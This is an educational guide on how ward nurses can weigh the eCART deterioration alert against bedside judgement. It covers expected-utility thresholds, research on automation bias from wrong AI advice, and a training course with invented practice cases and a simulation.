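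Pauker and Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their model with four possible results, each with a utility, a number for how good that result is:

- U₁: treated, and the condition is present
- U₂: treated, but the condition is absent
- U₃: not treated, but the condition is present
- U₄: not treated, and the condition is absent.

If p is the probability of the condition, treating has an expected utility of pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂, and not treating has pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄. Treating is the better choice when

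p(U₁ − U₃) > (1 − p)(U₄ − U₂).

The difference U₁ − U₃ is the benefit of acting rightly, and U₄ − U₂ is the harm of acting needlessly. Dividing both sides gives the rule:

p ÷ (1 − p) > harm ÷ benefit.

The left side is the odds of a true case. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the same threshold as a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm). The rule also works for decisions other than treatment, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care, an example from *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*

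At eCART's threshold of 93, the PPV is 8.9%, or roughly one true flag for every ten false ones (0.089 ÷ 0.911 ≈ 0.098). An action is worth taking on the flag alone if its benefit in a true case is more than about ten times its harm in a false one. The ratios below are invented, and a hospital's doctors and nurses would have to agree on ratios of their own.

| Action | Harm ÷ benefit | Lowest probability that justifies it | Justified at 8.9%? |
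|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat set of vital signs | 1 ÷ 200 = 0.005 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Asking a doctor to see the patient | 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04 | 3.8% | Yes |
| A risky treatment | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 20% | No |

Rough numbers are good enough when the action can do little harm. Repeating a set of observations takes a few minutes and may wake the patient, and the decision would be the same even if the ratio were fifteen times higher. For treatments, the ratio depends on the patient. A litre of fluid that does little harm to a healthy man of 40 could do great harm to someone whose kidneys can't remove it, so the same alert may justify giving fluid to the first patient but not the second.

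The odds also change with the tool. When Edelson and colleagues set several scores to the same sensitivity, the PPV was 6.3% for the Epic Deterioration Index, which is built into Epic's health record, and 17.3% for eCART at a threshold of 94. These give odds of 0.07 and 0.21. An action with a ratio of 0.1 would therefore be worth taking on a flag from eCART but not on one from the Epic index. This means a hospital can't copy its protocol from another that uses different software.

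The nurse's bedside findings change the odds again. Suppose cold, mottled hands occur in 60% of flagged patients who will deteriorate and in 10% of those who won't (invented figures). Finding them multiplies the odds by six, to about 0.59, or a probability of 37%. That exceeds the 20% in the table, but it isn't a reason to start a particular treatment. The deterioration that eCART predicts can come from infection, bleeding or a clot in the lung, and fluids or antibiotics help only some of these. Somebody has to find the cause first, because the decision to treat depends on the probability of the condition the treatment is for.

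The hospital should do this arithmetic when it meets to decide which actions to attach to an alert, so that nobody has to do it during a shift. Nurses need to remember only that weak evidence is enough to justify a quick check but not a dangerous treatment.

### Does clinical judgement always win?

"Clinical judgement always wins" is an attractive rule for a course because it is short and would have supported Hart. There is also a good argument for it. A nurse at the bedside can see how patients answer questions and how they walk, and Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the models lack important information like this.

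Nurses also miss deterioration. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of how health professionals see sepsis care. Most emergency nurses and resident physicians had limited knowledge of sepsis in the studies that examined this. Staff also did not consistently recognise its vaguer warning signs. Some professionals thought prediction tools were more useful to junior staff. If nurses always put their own judgement first, a new nurse will follow an uncertain impression over an alert that might have corrected it.

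Experienced clinicians can also dismiss alerts for poor reasons. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports that clinicians were reluctant to accept alerts without a raised white cell count. The developers therefore moved the alert from 1 hour after arrival to 1.5 hours so that more results would be back. Trust improved substantially, but the alert's technical performance hardly did. The clinicians had insisted on evidence that added little, and waiting for it delayed the alert by half an hour in a condition where time matters.

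It can be hard to know whether the nurse or the alert was right. *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise* (Nogueira and Gleason) supports nurses' judgement with the story of Maria, a home health nurse who gets an alert for a man with heart failure whose weight is up three pounds and whose blood pressure has risen. She hurries over and finds him laughing with his grandson after a weekend of his daughter's dumplings. The article treats this as a false alarm and reports that, after three like it in a month, Maria had begun to delay her response. The alarm may have been false, but sudden weight gain is a standard warning sign of fluid retention in heart failure, and salty food can cause it. Swollen ankles, crackles in the lungs or another gain the next morning would be better evidence than his good spirits, which don't rule it out.

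Her delay points to a mistake that a course should address. Most eCART alerts are false, but the PPV of 8.9% already reflects this, so a nurse who also treats it as a reason to dismiss a particular alert is counting it twice. If she dismissed every alert at the threshold of 93, she would be right about ten times out of eleven but would get no benefit from the tool. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Most of the unacknowledged alerts may well have been false, but the 13% figure alone doesn't show whether anyone looked at the patients.

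A better rule is that the nurse can rely on her own judgement over the tool's advice once she has seen the patient and can name what the tool lacked or got wrong. Hart, for example, could name the dialysis catheter. An experienced nurse's sense that an alert is wrong is worth taking seriously, but if she can't say why, she should repeat the observations or ask a colleague before closing the alert.

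### Concern needs no score, but dismissal needs a reason

A nurse who is worried about a patient should call for help whatever the tool shows. She should not have to justify the call as she would justify dismissing a warning from the tool, although both decisions rest on her judgement. A wrong dismissal can leave a deteriorating patient without treatment for hours, while a needless call takes up some of a doctor's time.

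A flag is also much stronger evidence than the absence of one. A flag at 93 raises the risk nearly sevenfold, from the average of 1.3% to 8.9%, so a nurse needs a reason to disregard it. But eCART left about half of the scores that came before deterioration unflagged, both in the prospective data and in the past records analysed in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. In the earlier invented example, an unflagged patient who worried an experienced nurse had a risk of nearly 6%, or odds of about 0.06. By the ratios in the table above, that is enough to ask a doctor to come.

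Some tools give no alert because they don't measure anything relevant. UC Davis Health piloted the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe told Scientific American that management had said it could help detect haemorrhagic strokes early. But she said those vital signs change late in a stroke, after slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking, none of which the sensor records. If a patient on that unit had slurred his words, the lack of a BioButton alert would not have been a reason to rule out a stroke. The hospital decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

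Asking nurses to explain each flagged score separately would also take time away from patients on a ward with more than 20 flagged scores a shift. One reason can cover repeat alerts for the same patient until something changes, and a few words are enough, such as "probe off, saturation now 97%". The hospital's written procedure must specify where nurses record the reason and who supports them if a supervisor objects.

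### Three cases

The clinical details below are invented, apart from the outline of the postoperative case, which comes from Nogueira and Gleason.

A woman due to go home tomorrow after surgery has an eCART score of 95, but she looks better than her score. She is anxious and her heart rate is always slightly high, but her colour and breathing have improved since yesterday. The nurse takes a full set of observations. Her pulse is 98, compared with 94 before the operation, and her other observations are normal. The wound is dry and neither calf is swollen.

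The nurse has no reason to reject the score, because the patient meets the criteria, the inputs are sound, and normal readings now are weak evidence of how the patient will be over the next 24 hours. There is also nothing to treat. She repeats the observations in an hour and makes sure the doctor knows about the alert before the discharge is confirmed. If the patient's pulse climbs or the patient becomes breathless, she calls for help at once, because a clot or bleeding could explain both.

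A sepsis tool correctly flags a 58-year-old man with a temperature of 38.9 °C, a pulse of 118 and a productive cough. The protocol's standard antibiotic is a penicillin, which is wrong for him because his record lists anaphylaxis to penicillin.

The nurse accepts the score but doesn't give the drug because of the patient's allergy. She immediately calls the prescriber, reports the observations and the allergy, and asks for an alternative. While she waits, she takes the blood cultures the protocol allows. For probable sepsis without shock, SCCM recommends giving antibiotics ideally within an hour of recognition, and her objection doesn't extend that time. If the prescriber hasn't answered within ten minutes, she calls the next more senior clinician.

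A 66-year-old man with dark skin is on his second day of treatment for pneumonia. His eCART score is 58 and his oxygen saturation reads a normal 95%. He has started to sit forward to breathe, and he keeps pulling at his blanket but can't say why.

The nurse calls the doctor now and asks for an arterial blood gas, which measures oxygen in the blood directly. She describes the patient's breathing and restlessness first and mentions the score only if the doctor asks. The sepsis guidelines warn that finger-probe readings are less accurate in patients with darker skin. Nogueira and Gleason cite research on patients whose oxygen looked normal on the monitor but was low. Nurses were 48% more likely to document contacting a doctor or other provider in the four hours before one of these episodes of undetected low oxygen. If the blood gas comes back normal, the patient has had a needle in the wrist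 and the doctor has spent a few minutes on the call, and the nurse should still make the same call next time.

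## What experiments show about following right and wrong advice

Several research teams have tested whether clinicians notice a tool's errors by giving them a mixture of right and wrong advice and comparing their decisions. Wrong advice made participants' decisions worse in every experiment described here, including one in which all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

### Nursing students and a misleading prediction

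The experiment closest to ward nursing took place at Ohio State University. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely. Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They always saw the patient's demographic data, vital signs and laboratory results, and the researchers varied what else was on the screen:

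- no AI output
- a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the percentage and the annotations.

Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for the others. Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

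Performance can fall by more than 100% if it is measured as the gap between two ratings, which is probably how it was measured here. Suppose that, without AI, participants rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. A 100% loss closes the gap, so both groups get the same rating. A 120% loss makes the gap −0.6, so participants are slightly more concerned about the patients who were not in danger. This reading fits the researchers' report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

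Participants handled many of these cases easily without the tool. The vital signs and laboratory results that had led them to the right answer were still on the screen but no longer had much influence on their decisions.

Adding the annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results, and on their own they had a weaker effect in the same direction as the predictions. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, also reports that explanations can lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much. A hospital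 therefore shouldn't count a panel of "contributing factors" as a safeguard until someone has tested it with wrong scores.

Neither account of the Ohio State experiment mentions whether the researchers warned participants that the predictions could be wrong, so the results don't show whether a warned nurse would do better. But Morey and colleagues found in further analyses that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were right. They argue that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants were neither careless nor deliberately leaving the decision to the software. If so, telling nurses to stay alert will achieve little, because they will believe they are already judging for themselves.

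The losses may be smaller on a ward. Nearly all the participants were students, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to support a separate conclusion, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. Participants also couldn't speak to the patient or repeat a blood pressure, which is how a ward nurse would find many errors, though a nurse in a remote monitoring room can't do this either. The 96% to 120% figure applies to the most misleading predictions, not to ordinary false alerts.

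### Wrong advice about a wound

Wrong advice can mislead clinicians even when the evidence is in a single picture. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) showed wound photographs to 223 physicians and nurses and asked whether the skin at the wound's edge was macerated (softened by moisture). The participants first judged photographs without AI, then made 1,338 decisions with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong.

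A correct recommendation was associated with ten times the odds of a correct decision. For someone with a 50% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 1, ten times the odds would be 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy correspondingly. The overall effect of introducing the AI was unclear, so an evaluation that reported only the average would have missed both effects.

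*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier paper by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, apparently describes the same experiment. The analysis covered 210 participants, 133 of them nurses. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers had not told participants that errors were possible. Nurses agreed with the wrong recommendations 39% of the time and physicians 38%, counting each "not sure" as half an agreement. Some participants would have misjudged the photograph without any advice, so these rates are not entirely due to the AI.

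After adjusting for training and other factors, the researchers found that physicians agreed with wrong advice about nine percentage points less often than nurses. But profession had no significant effect in the 2026 analysis, which measured a different outcome. The difference is too inconsistent to justify telling a class that nurses are more likely than physicians to accept wrong advice.

Skill in judging wounds made a more consistent difference. Participants with certified wound care training agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without. People who had judged the first photographs well were also less likely to be misled. The researchers didn't assign the wound training at random, and nurses who choose such a course may already be better at the task. Still, the finding suggests that training nurses to recognise deterioration, as well as to use a tool,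 could help protect them from the tool's errors.

The experiment tested image classification, where a nurse who doubts a recommendation can look at the photograph again. She can't check a 24-hour forecast that way, so wrong forecasts may be harder to resist than wrong wound assessments, though this experiment can't show that.

### How much experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, provided earlier evidence that experience reduces the effect of wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion*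 gives the share of mammograms that radiologists at each level of experience rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on correct advice would miss the difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong.

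AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another study, in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a cancer case was negative. The readers also fixed their eyes on these cases less often and for less time. A low score on a ward could have a similar effect if it leads a nurse to look at the patient more briefly, although a patient, unlike a mammogram, can call out or change colour.

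Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI error. The 45-study review found mixed results on how much experienced clinicians gain from AI. In the wound experiment, participants with longer work experience made more accurate decisions, but age had no effect. These findings would fit together if skill at the particular judgement protects people from AI errors, since years of work often bring that skill but don't guarantee it. A nurse with 20 years in an operating theatre may be no better than a new graduate at spotting early sepsis on a medical ward.

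### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which included how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

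The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

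Physicians in the trial were still misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training, much more than most hospitals could give their nurses for one tool. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. The results also can't show how nurses would respond to an alert, because a language model can offer a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, while an eCART score is only a number. The physicians also worked from text, so they had no patient to examine.

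### Does knowing the error rate change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from people with no clinical role. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) summarises experiments by Yin and colleagues in which members of the public predicted, with help from a machine-learning model, whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. The researchers told different groups different things about the model's accuracy.

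People told that the model was right 60% of the time agreed with it in about 75% of cases, while those told it was right 95% of the time agreed in 82%. Agreement was only seven points higher even though the stated error rate was 5% instead of 40%. People with little idea of their own may sensibly follow a model that is right 60% of the time, so the high agreement isn't all automation bias. Even so, the figures suggest that people respond to a stated error rate in the right direction, but weakly.

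The counts and grids that trainers use to teach positive predictive value (PPV) can correct a false belief about how many flags are right. But a nurse who can state the PPV correctly may still follow the next wrong score, and the PPV doesn't help her pick out which flags are right. She also needs the bedside check, which gives her a way to find the errors.

### Judging before seeing the output

If a prediction changes how nurses see a patient, they could form their own view first. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted each image without AI, then saw the AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct. It fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students.

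The loss is much smaller than in the mammography experiment, possibly because the students judged the images before seeing the AI's advice. But the two studies also used different images, readers and scoring, so the order may have made no difference. A proper test would randomise some readers to see the AI's advice first. Even after judging first, the students still changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

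A brief look at the patient before the alert may not be enough to protect a nurse from wrong predictions. In an experiment on acute respiratory failure, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, let clinicians read the full case before the AI's predictions appeared. The clinicians didn't have to record a decision until they had seen the predictions, and wrong ones still lowered their accuracy. A nurse could reasonably say or write down her level of concern before opening the score. This takes a few seconds and gives her something to compare with the score if the two disagree. She can't do this when an alert brings her to the patient, but she can still examine him before reading the list of factors behind the alert.

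### Practising with errors

Pilots and anaesthetists rehearse equipment failures in simulators, and a similar exercise for prediction tools seems sensible. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students had a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through diagnostic cases in a web application with a built-in chatbot. Exercises like this allow students to be misled without putting patients at risk.

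None of the experiments described here tested whether practice with feedback makes nurses better at catching a tool's errors on a real ward, so the case for it is indirect. Wrong advice still has a large effect on people after warnings or general AI training, and people skilled at the underlying judgement are better at resisting it. Nurses can train that skill by practising on cases where the tool is wrong, with an immediate explanation of what they could have noticed. The practice cases also need to include correct alerts.

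### Hiding the doubtful predictions

Another remedy is for the tool to show no prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this "selective prediction" on 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine. The clinicians had to decide which of three common causes of acute respiratory failure to treat (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and a patient could have more than one. They assessed three cases without AI and six with it. Of the clinicians, 125 were randomly assigned to see every prediction. For the other 134, the software replaced predictions that were likely to be wrong with a message that the model "defers to you".

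For conditions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without it and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Hiding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy.

But the clinicians then left more conditions untreated than when they worked without AI. The increase was greatest among those who had not used AI in their practice before. They may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong. If so, they did this even though they had to tick a box before starting to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The researchers point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure.

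The test conditions also favored selective prediction more than hospital conditions would. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A real tool has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will sometimes show a wrong prediction that it rated as likely to be correct.

AHI shows a gray bar when it withholds an output. This experiment involved different software and decisions, but it suggests that putting "gray does not mean stable" on a slide won't be enough. Nurses need to practise on cases where the bar is gray and the patient is unstable.

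### Warnings about a particular recommendation

A general warning applies to every output, so it doesn't help a clinician decide which one to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more specific warning. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional help from a newer ChatGPT model, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other language models.

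The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both warnings together, so it can't show how much the traffic light contributed. The traffic light seems more useful because it was the only warning that changed from case to case, and the small response to stated accuracy in the speed-dating experiments supports this. But the lower end of the interval is close to zero, and this was another small trial with written cases.

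Wards have information about the inputs to each eCART score, such as the age of the last observations, but they don't have three more deterioration models to rate the score. A hospital could ask its vendor to display this information next to the score. If the display works as the traffic light seems to have done, it would lead nurses to doubt the scores that deserve it. None of these studies tested such a display, and a green light on a wrong score could make matters worse.

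### When nurses stop responding

The experiments on automation bias provide little evidence about alert fatigue. Participants saw between six and 50 cases, and in the experiments that report a proportion, 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong. At eCART's threshold of 93, about ten flags in eleven are false, and a ward nurse sees them for months. Fatigue develops only with that kind of repetition, so a one-hour experiment is unlikely to show it.

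Evidence from hospitals shows that clinicians leave many alerts unanswered, but it is harder to establish why. Clinicians acknowledged 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts, for example, and nurses who did not respond to the rest may have been exhausted or may have already known about the sepsis. Fatigue is clearer in the case of Maria, the home health nurse, but that is only one case.

To show alert fatigue, a study would have to find that nurses respond more slowly to true alerts as the number of recent false ones rises. A fall in the overall response to alerts isn't enough, because nurses may have learned to recognise the false ones. That would be an improvement, provided they still answered the true ones as quickly.

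The same nurse can learn to ignore eCART's flags, because most are false, and to rely too heavily on the absence of a flag, because 99.3% of unflagged scores are not followed by deterioration. Kücking and colleagues cite a study outside healthcare in which high reliability and long experience with a system increased trust and reduced users' performance. On a ward, a case the tool misses could therefore be more dangerous after a year of use than in the first week, even if the software hasn't changed.

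Remedies for one problem can worsen the other. For example, raising the alert threshold should reduce alert fatigue, but it would leave more deteriorating patients unflagged, and nurses may have learned to find the absence of an alert reassuring.

### Where the 89% accuracy figure comes from

Tajima used a simulation, published in *JMIR Nursing*, to estimate how accurate a tool would have to be to largely avoid these problems. For inexperienced nurses doing highly complex tasks, the tool needed an accuracy of at least 0.89 to keep errors below 10%, or 0.78 to keep them below 20%. A manager would need to know how the model produces these figures before using them as a purchasing standard.

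The model has two steps. First, it estimates reliance, the probability that a nurse follows the AI:

reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

Here A is the AI's accuracy from 0 to 1, E is the nurse's experience (0 for none, 1 for ten years) and C is the complexity of the task (0 for low, 1 for high). Second, the model multiplies reliance by the AI's error rate:

error = reliance × (1 − A)

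For a new nurse (E = 0) with a complex task (C = 1), reliance is about 0.94 when the AI's accuracy is 0.89. Multiplying this by the AI's error rate of 0.11 gives an error rate of about 10%. At an accuracy of 0.7, the same calculation gives about 26%.

Only the first two numbers in the reliance formula, 0.471 and 0.201, come from data. Tajima fitted them to nine data points from three experiments in which 3,502 members of the public predicted speed-dating outcomes. Tajima chose the other four on theoretical grounds, assuming that experience reduces reliance and complexity increases it. For a nurse with ten years' experience and a simple task, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.81, and the whole difference between 0.81 and 0.89 comes from those assumptions.

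The figure of 0.89 also depends very little on psychology. A nurse who always followed the AI would make an error whenever it did, so the AI would need an accuracy of 0.90 to keep her errors below 10%. The model estimates a new nurse's reliance at 94%, so its figure is almost the same. The narrow uncertainty range, 0.88 to 0.90, reflects only the fit to the speed-dating data, not uncertainty about whether nurses behave like those participants.

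The main version of the model also assumes that a nurse who rejects the AI's advice is always right. Tajima ran a second version that includes the nurse's own errors. If the nurse is right 80% of the time when deciding alone, the error rate at an accuracy of 0.89 rises from about 10% to 11%. The increase is small only because the nurse in the model rarely decides alone. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative and calls for tests with nurses.

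Even with data from nurses, a single accuracy figure would be the wrong standard for a deterioration tool. Accuracy counts every correct result equally, and most results concern patients who are not about to deteriorate. In AgileMD's data, eCART at a threshold of 93 classified about 93% of scores correctly. That passes the 0.89 test, but eCART failed to flag half of the scores that preceded deterioration. Software that never flagged anyone would have an even higher accuracy.

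## Building the course

None of the experiments above tested a complete course for ward nurses, so a trainer has to build one from partial evidence and from what hospitals learned when they introduced similar tools. The course below is for eCART on an adult ward. The same order would suit other tools, but most of the content would have to change.

### Objectives a trainer can observe

"Understands the limitations of AI" is a poor objective because nobody can watch a nurse do it. Each objective should name an action that a trainer can see or hear. After the eCART course, a nurse should be able to

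- state that the score forecasts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours
- decide from the record whether a patient meets the patient criteria
- find the time of the observations behind a score
- tell a colleague roughly how many of the ward's alerts turn out to be true
- complete the bedside sequence and report her findings before the score
- disregard an alert and give a reason, or decline the attached action and get another order
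- call for help about a patient who has no alert.

A course built around alerts will easily leave out the last item, since nothing on the screen prompts it.

### A sample timetable

| Part | Time | What the nurses do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward sheet | 10 minutes | Use the one-page sheet to answer questions about three patients | Judgement |
| Ward numbers | 20 minutes | Fill in the 10,000-score table and sort a deck of alerts | Experiments on counts, none with ward nurses |
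| Practice cases | 50 minutes | Judge 12 cases, with feedback after each | Indirect, from experiments with wrong advice |
| Simulation | 60 minutes | Work through two bedside scenarios in small groups | Judgement |
| Supervised use | First four weeks | Talk through real alerts with a peer trainer | Judgement |
| Refresher | 15 minutes every three months | Judge two new cases, one of them a missed deterioration | Judgement |

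The classroom parts take 140 minutes, or about 93 hours of paid time for a ward with 40 nurses. *N.U.R.S.E.S. embracing artificial intelligence* (Hoelscher and Pugh, 2025), a guide to AI literacy for nurses, recommends that nurse leaders fund and protect this time, especially when a tool is being introduced. Without protected time, nurses will do the course during their breaks or rush through it on night shifts.

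A course may not need to be this long. The CONCERN trial planned about 30 minutes of training and still found lower mortality on the wards that used the tool. A trainer who gets only half an hour should keep the ward sheet and six of the cases. The arithmetic can be cut first, because people in the speed-dating experiments responded only weakly to a stated error rate.

### Choosing the practice cases

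The trainer has to include a higher proportion of true alerts and missed deteriorations than nurses would see on a ward, because a small random sample could contain neither. eCART's positive predictive value is 8.9%, so a class that worked through 12 randomly chosen alerts would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no true alert (0.911¹² ≈ 0.33). Missed deteriorations are rarer still, at about one in every 138 unflagged scores.

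But nurses also draw conclusions from the mix of practice cases. If half the practice alerts are true, they may expect the same on the ward and be disappointed within a week. If most of the cases contain a fault, they may conclude that the software is broken. Instructors can avoid this by teaching error rates and the skill of judging alerts in separate exercises, and telling the class which is which.

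To teach error rates, the trainer can make a deck of 23 cards, one for each flagged score in a shift on the invented 24-bed ward, and mark two on the back as true alarms. Nurses turn the cards over one at a time, which takes a couple of minutes and gives them a rough sense of how tedious it is to check mostly false alarms. To practice deciding when to disregard the tool's advice, the class works through 12 cases chosen for what they teach.

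| Type of case | Number | Example | What nurses practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alert | 3 | Score of 96 in a man who looks well and goes to intensive care 15 hours later | Keeping watch although the readings are normal |
| False alert | 3 | Score of 94 after a restless night, then an uneventful stay | Checking properly before closing the alert |
| Correct low score | 2 | Score of 20 in a woman recovering as expected | Leaving a well patient alone |
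| Missed deterioration | 2 | Score of 60 and new confusion, six hours before transfer | Calling without an alert |
| Patient out of scope | 1 | Old ward score still in the record after transfer to intensive care | Setting the score aside and continuing care |
| Faulty input | 1 | Another patient's blood pressure charted in this record | Finding and correcting the entry |

The set needs the two correct low scores because without them every unflagged patient would be about to collapse. Patients' appearance shouldn't reveal which alerts are true either. If the patients with true alerts all look grey and those with false alerts all look well, nurses will learn to judge alerts by appearance, which is a weak test of a 24-hour forecast.

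The best source of teaching cases is the hospital's own records from the period when the alerts were hidden. Duke University Hospital ran Sepsis Watch, a sepsis prediction tool for its emergency department, silently for three months before launch. During that period, clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold (Sendak, 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*). A hospital that does the same review can keep the clearest cases for teaching.

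Someone has to read the patient's full chart before the course uses an alert as an example of a false one. If the patient was very ill and recovered with treatment on the ward, the alert was correct, and calling it false would mislead the class.

Some tools need a training case in which the patient gets no score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego that labels a patient "indeterminate" when the data look wrong or unlike anything in its training. The course should also include a case about an outage. Sepsis Watch was running for 99.34% of its six-month pilot, which left about 29 hours without it, and on one occasion the data stopped updating.

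### Judging first, then feedback

For each case, the nurse first reads the chart without the tool's score. She writes down her level of concern from 0 to 10 and what she would do next. Then she turns the page, sees the score and writes down both again. The trainer reveals the outcome straight away, points to the earliest clue in the chart and explains what information the tool had. Each case gets about four minutes, which is only enough time for these steps.

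Comparing the nurse's ratings before and after she sees the score shows the trainer how it changed her judgement. Suppose she rates a newly confused man at 7, sees a score of 60 and lowers her rating to 4, and he goes to intensive care that evening. Her clinical judgement was good, but she let the score override it. A final rating alone would not distinguish her from a nurse who rated him at 4 both times and needs teaching about confusion as a warning sign.

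Feedback has to cover the reasoning as well as the result. If a nurse dismissed a false alert without checking anything, the trainer should explain that the decision was right only by luck. Nurses will be more honest if the trainer collects the ratings anonymously and reads out only the totals ("eight of you lowered your concern after the score").

### One simulation in full

This invented scenario needs two nurses, someone to play the patient, and a colleague to play the charge nurse. It runs for 12 minutes and is followed by a 15-minute debriefing.

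A 72-year-old woman is on her third day of antibiotics for an infected leg. She takes bisoprolol (a beta-blocker) and aspirin, and yesterday she started naproxen for the pain. At the 19:00 handover the day nurse says, "Leg's improving, no alerts, probably home on Thursday."

**Chart.** The nurses receive the first three columns at the start. They get the fourth only by taking the measurements.

| | 08:00 | 14:05 | 18:10, unconfirmed | 19:20, if measured |
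|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 138/78 | 134/76 | 112/66 | 98/58 |
| Pulse | 68 | 70 | 84 | 94 |
| Breaths per minute | 16 | 16 | 20 | 22 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Temperature | 37.4 °C | 37.2 °C | 37.0 °C | 36.8 °C |

Her haemoglobin was normal yesterday morning, and nobody has repeated the test.

**Output.** eCART shows 38, with no alert.

The hidden fault is that the score uses the observations from 14:05. The bedside monitor sent another set at 18:10, but the software hasn't used it because no professional has confirmed it. The patient is bleeding from her stomach. She is pale and light-headed. She passed a black stool this afternoon but will mention it only if someone asks.

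The nurse is expected to write down her concern before opening the score. She then looks at the patient and asks her about dizziness and bleeding. She notices that the latest confirmed observations are more than five hours old, takes a full set and repeats the blood pressure with a manual cuff. Then she calls the doctor or the rapid response team at once. She reports the fall in pressure, the pulse of 94 despite bisoprolol, the pallor and the black stool, and asks for an urgent review, a repeat haemoglobin and a decision on the three drugs. Her colleague stays with the patient, and the nurse does the charting after the call.

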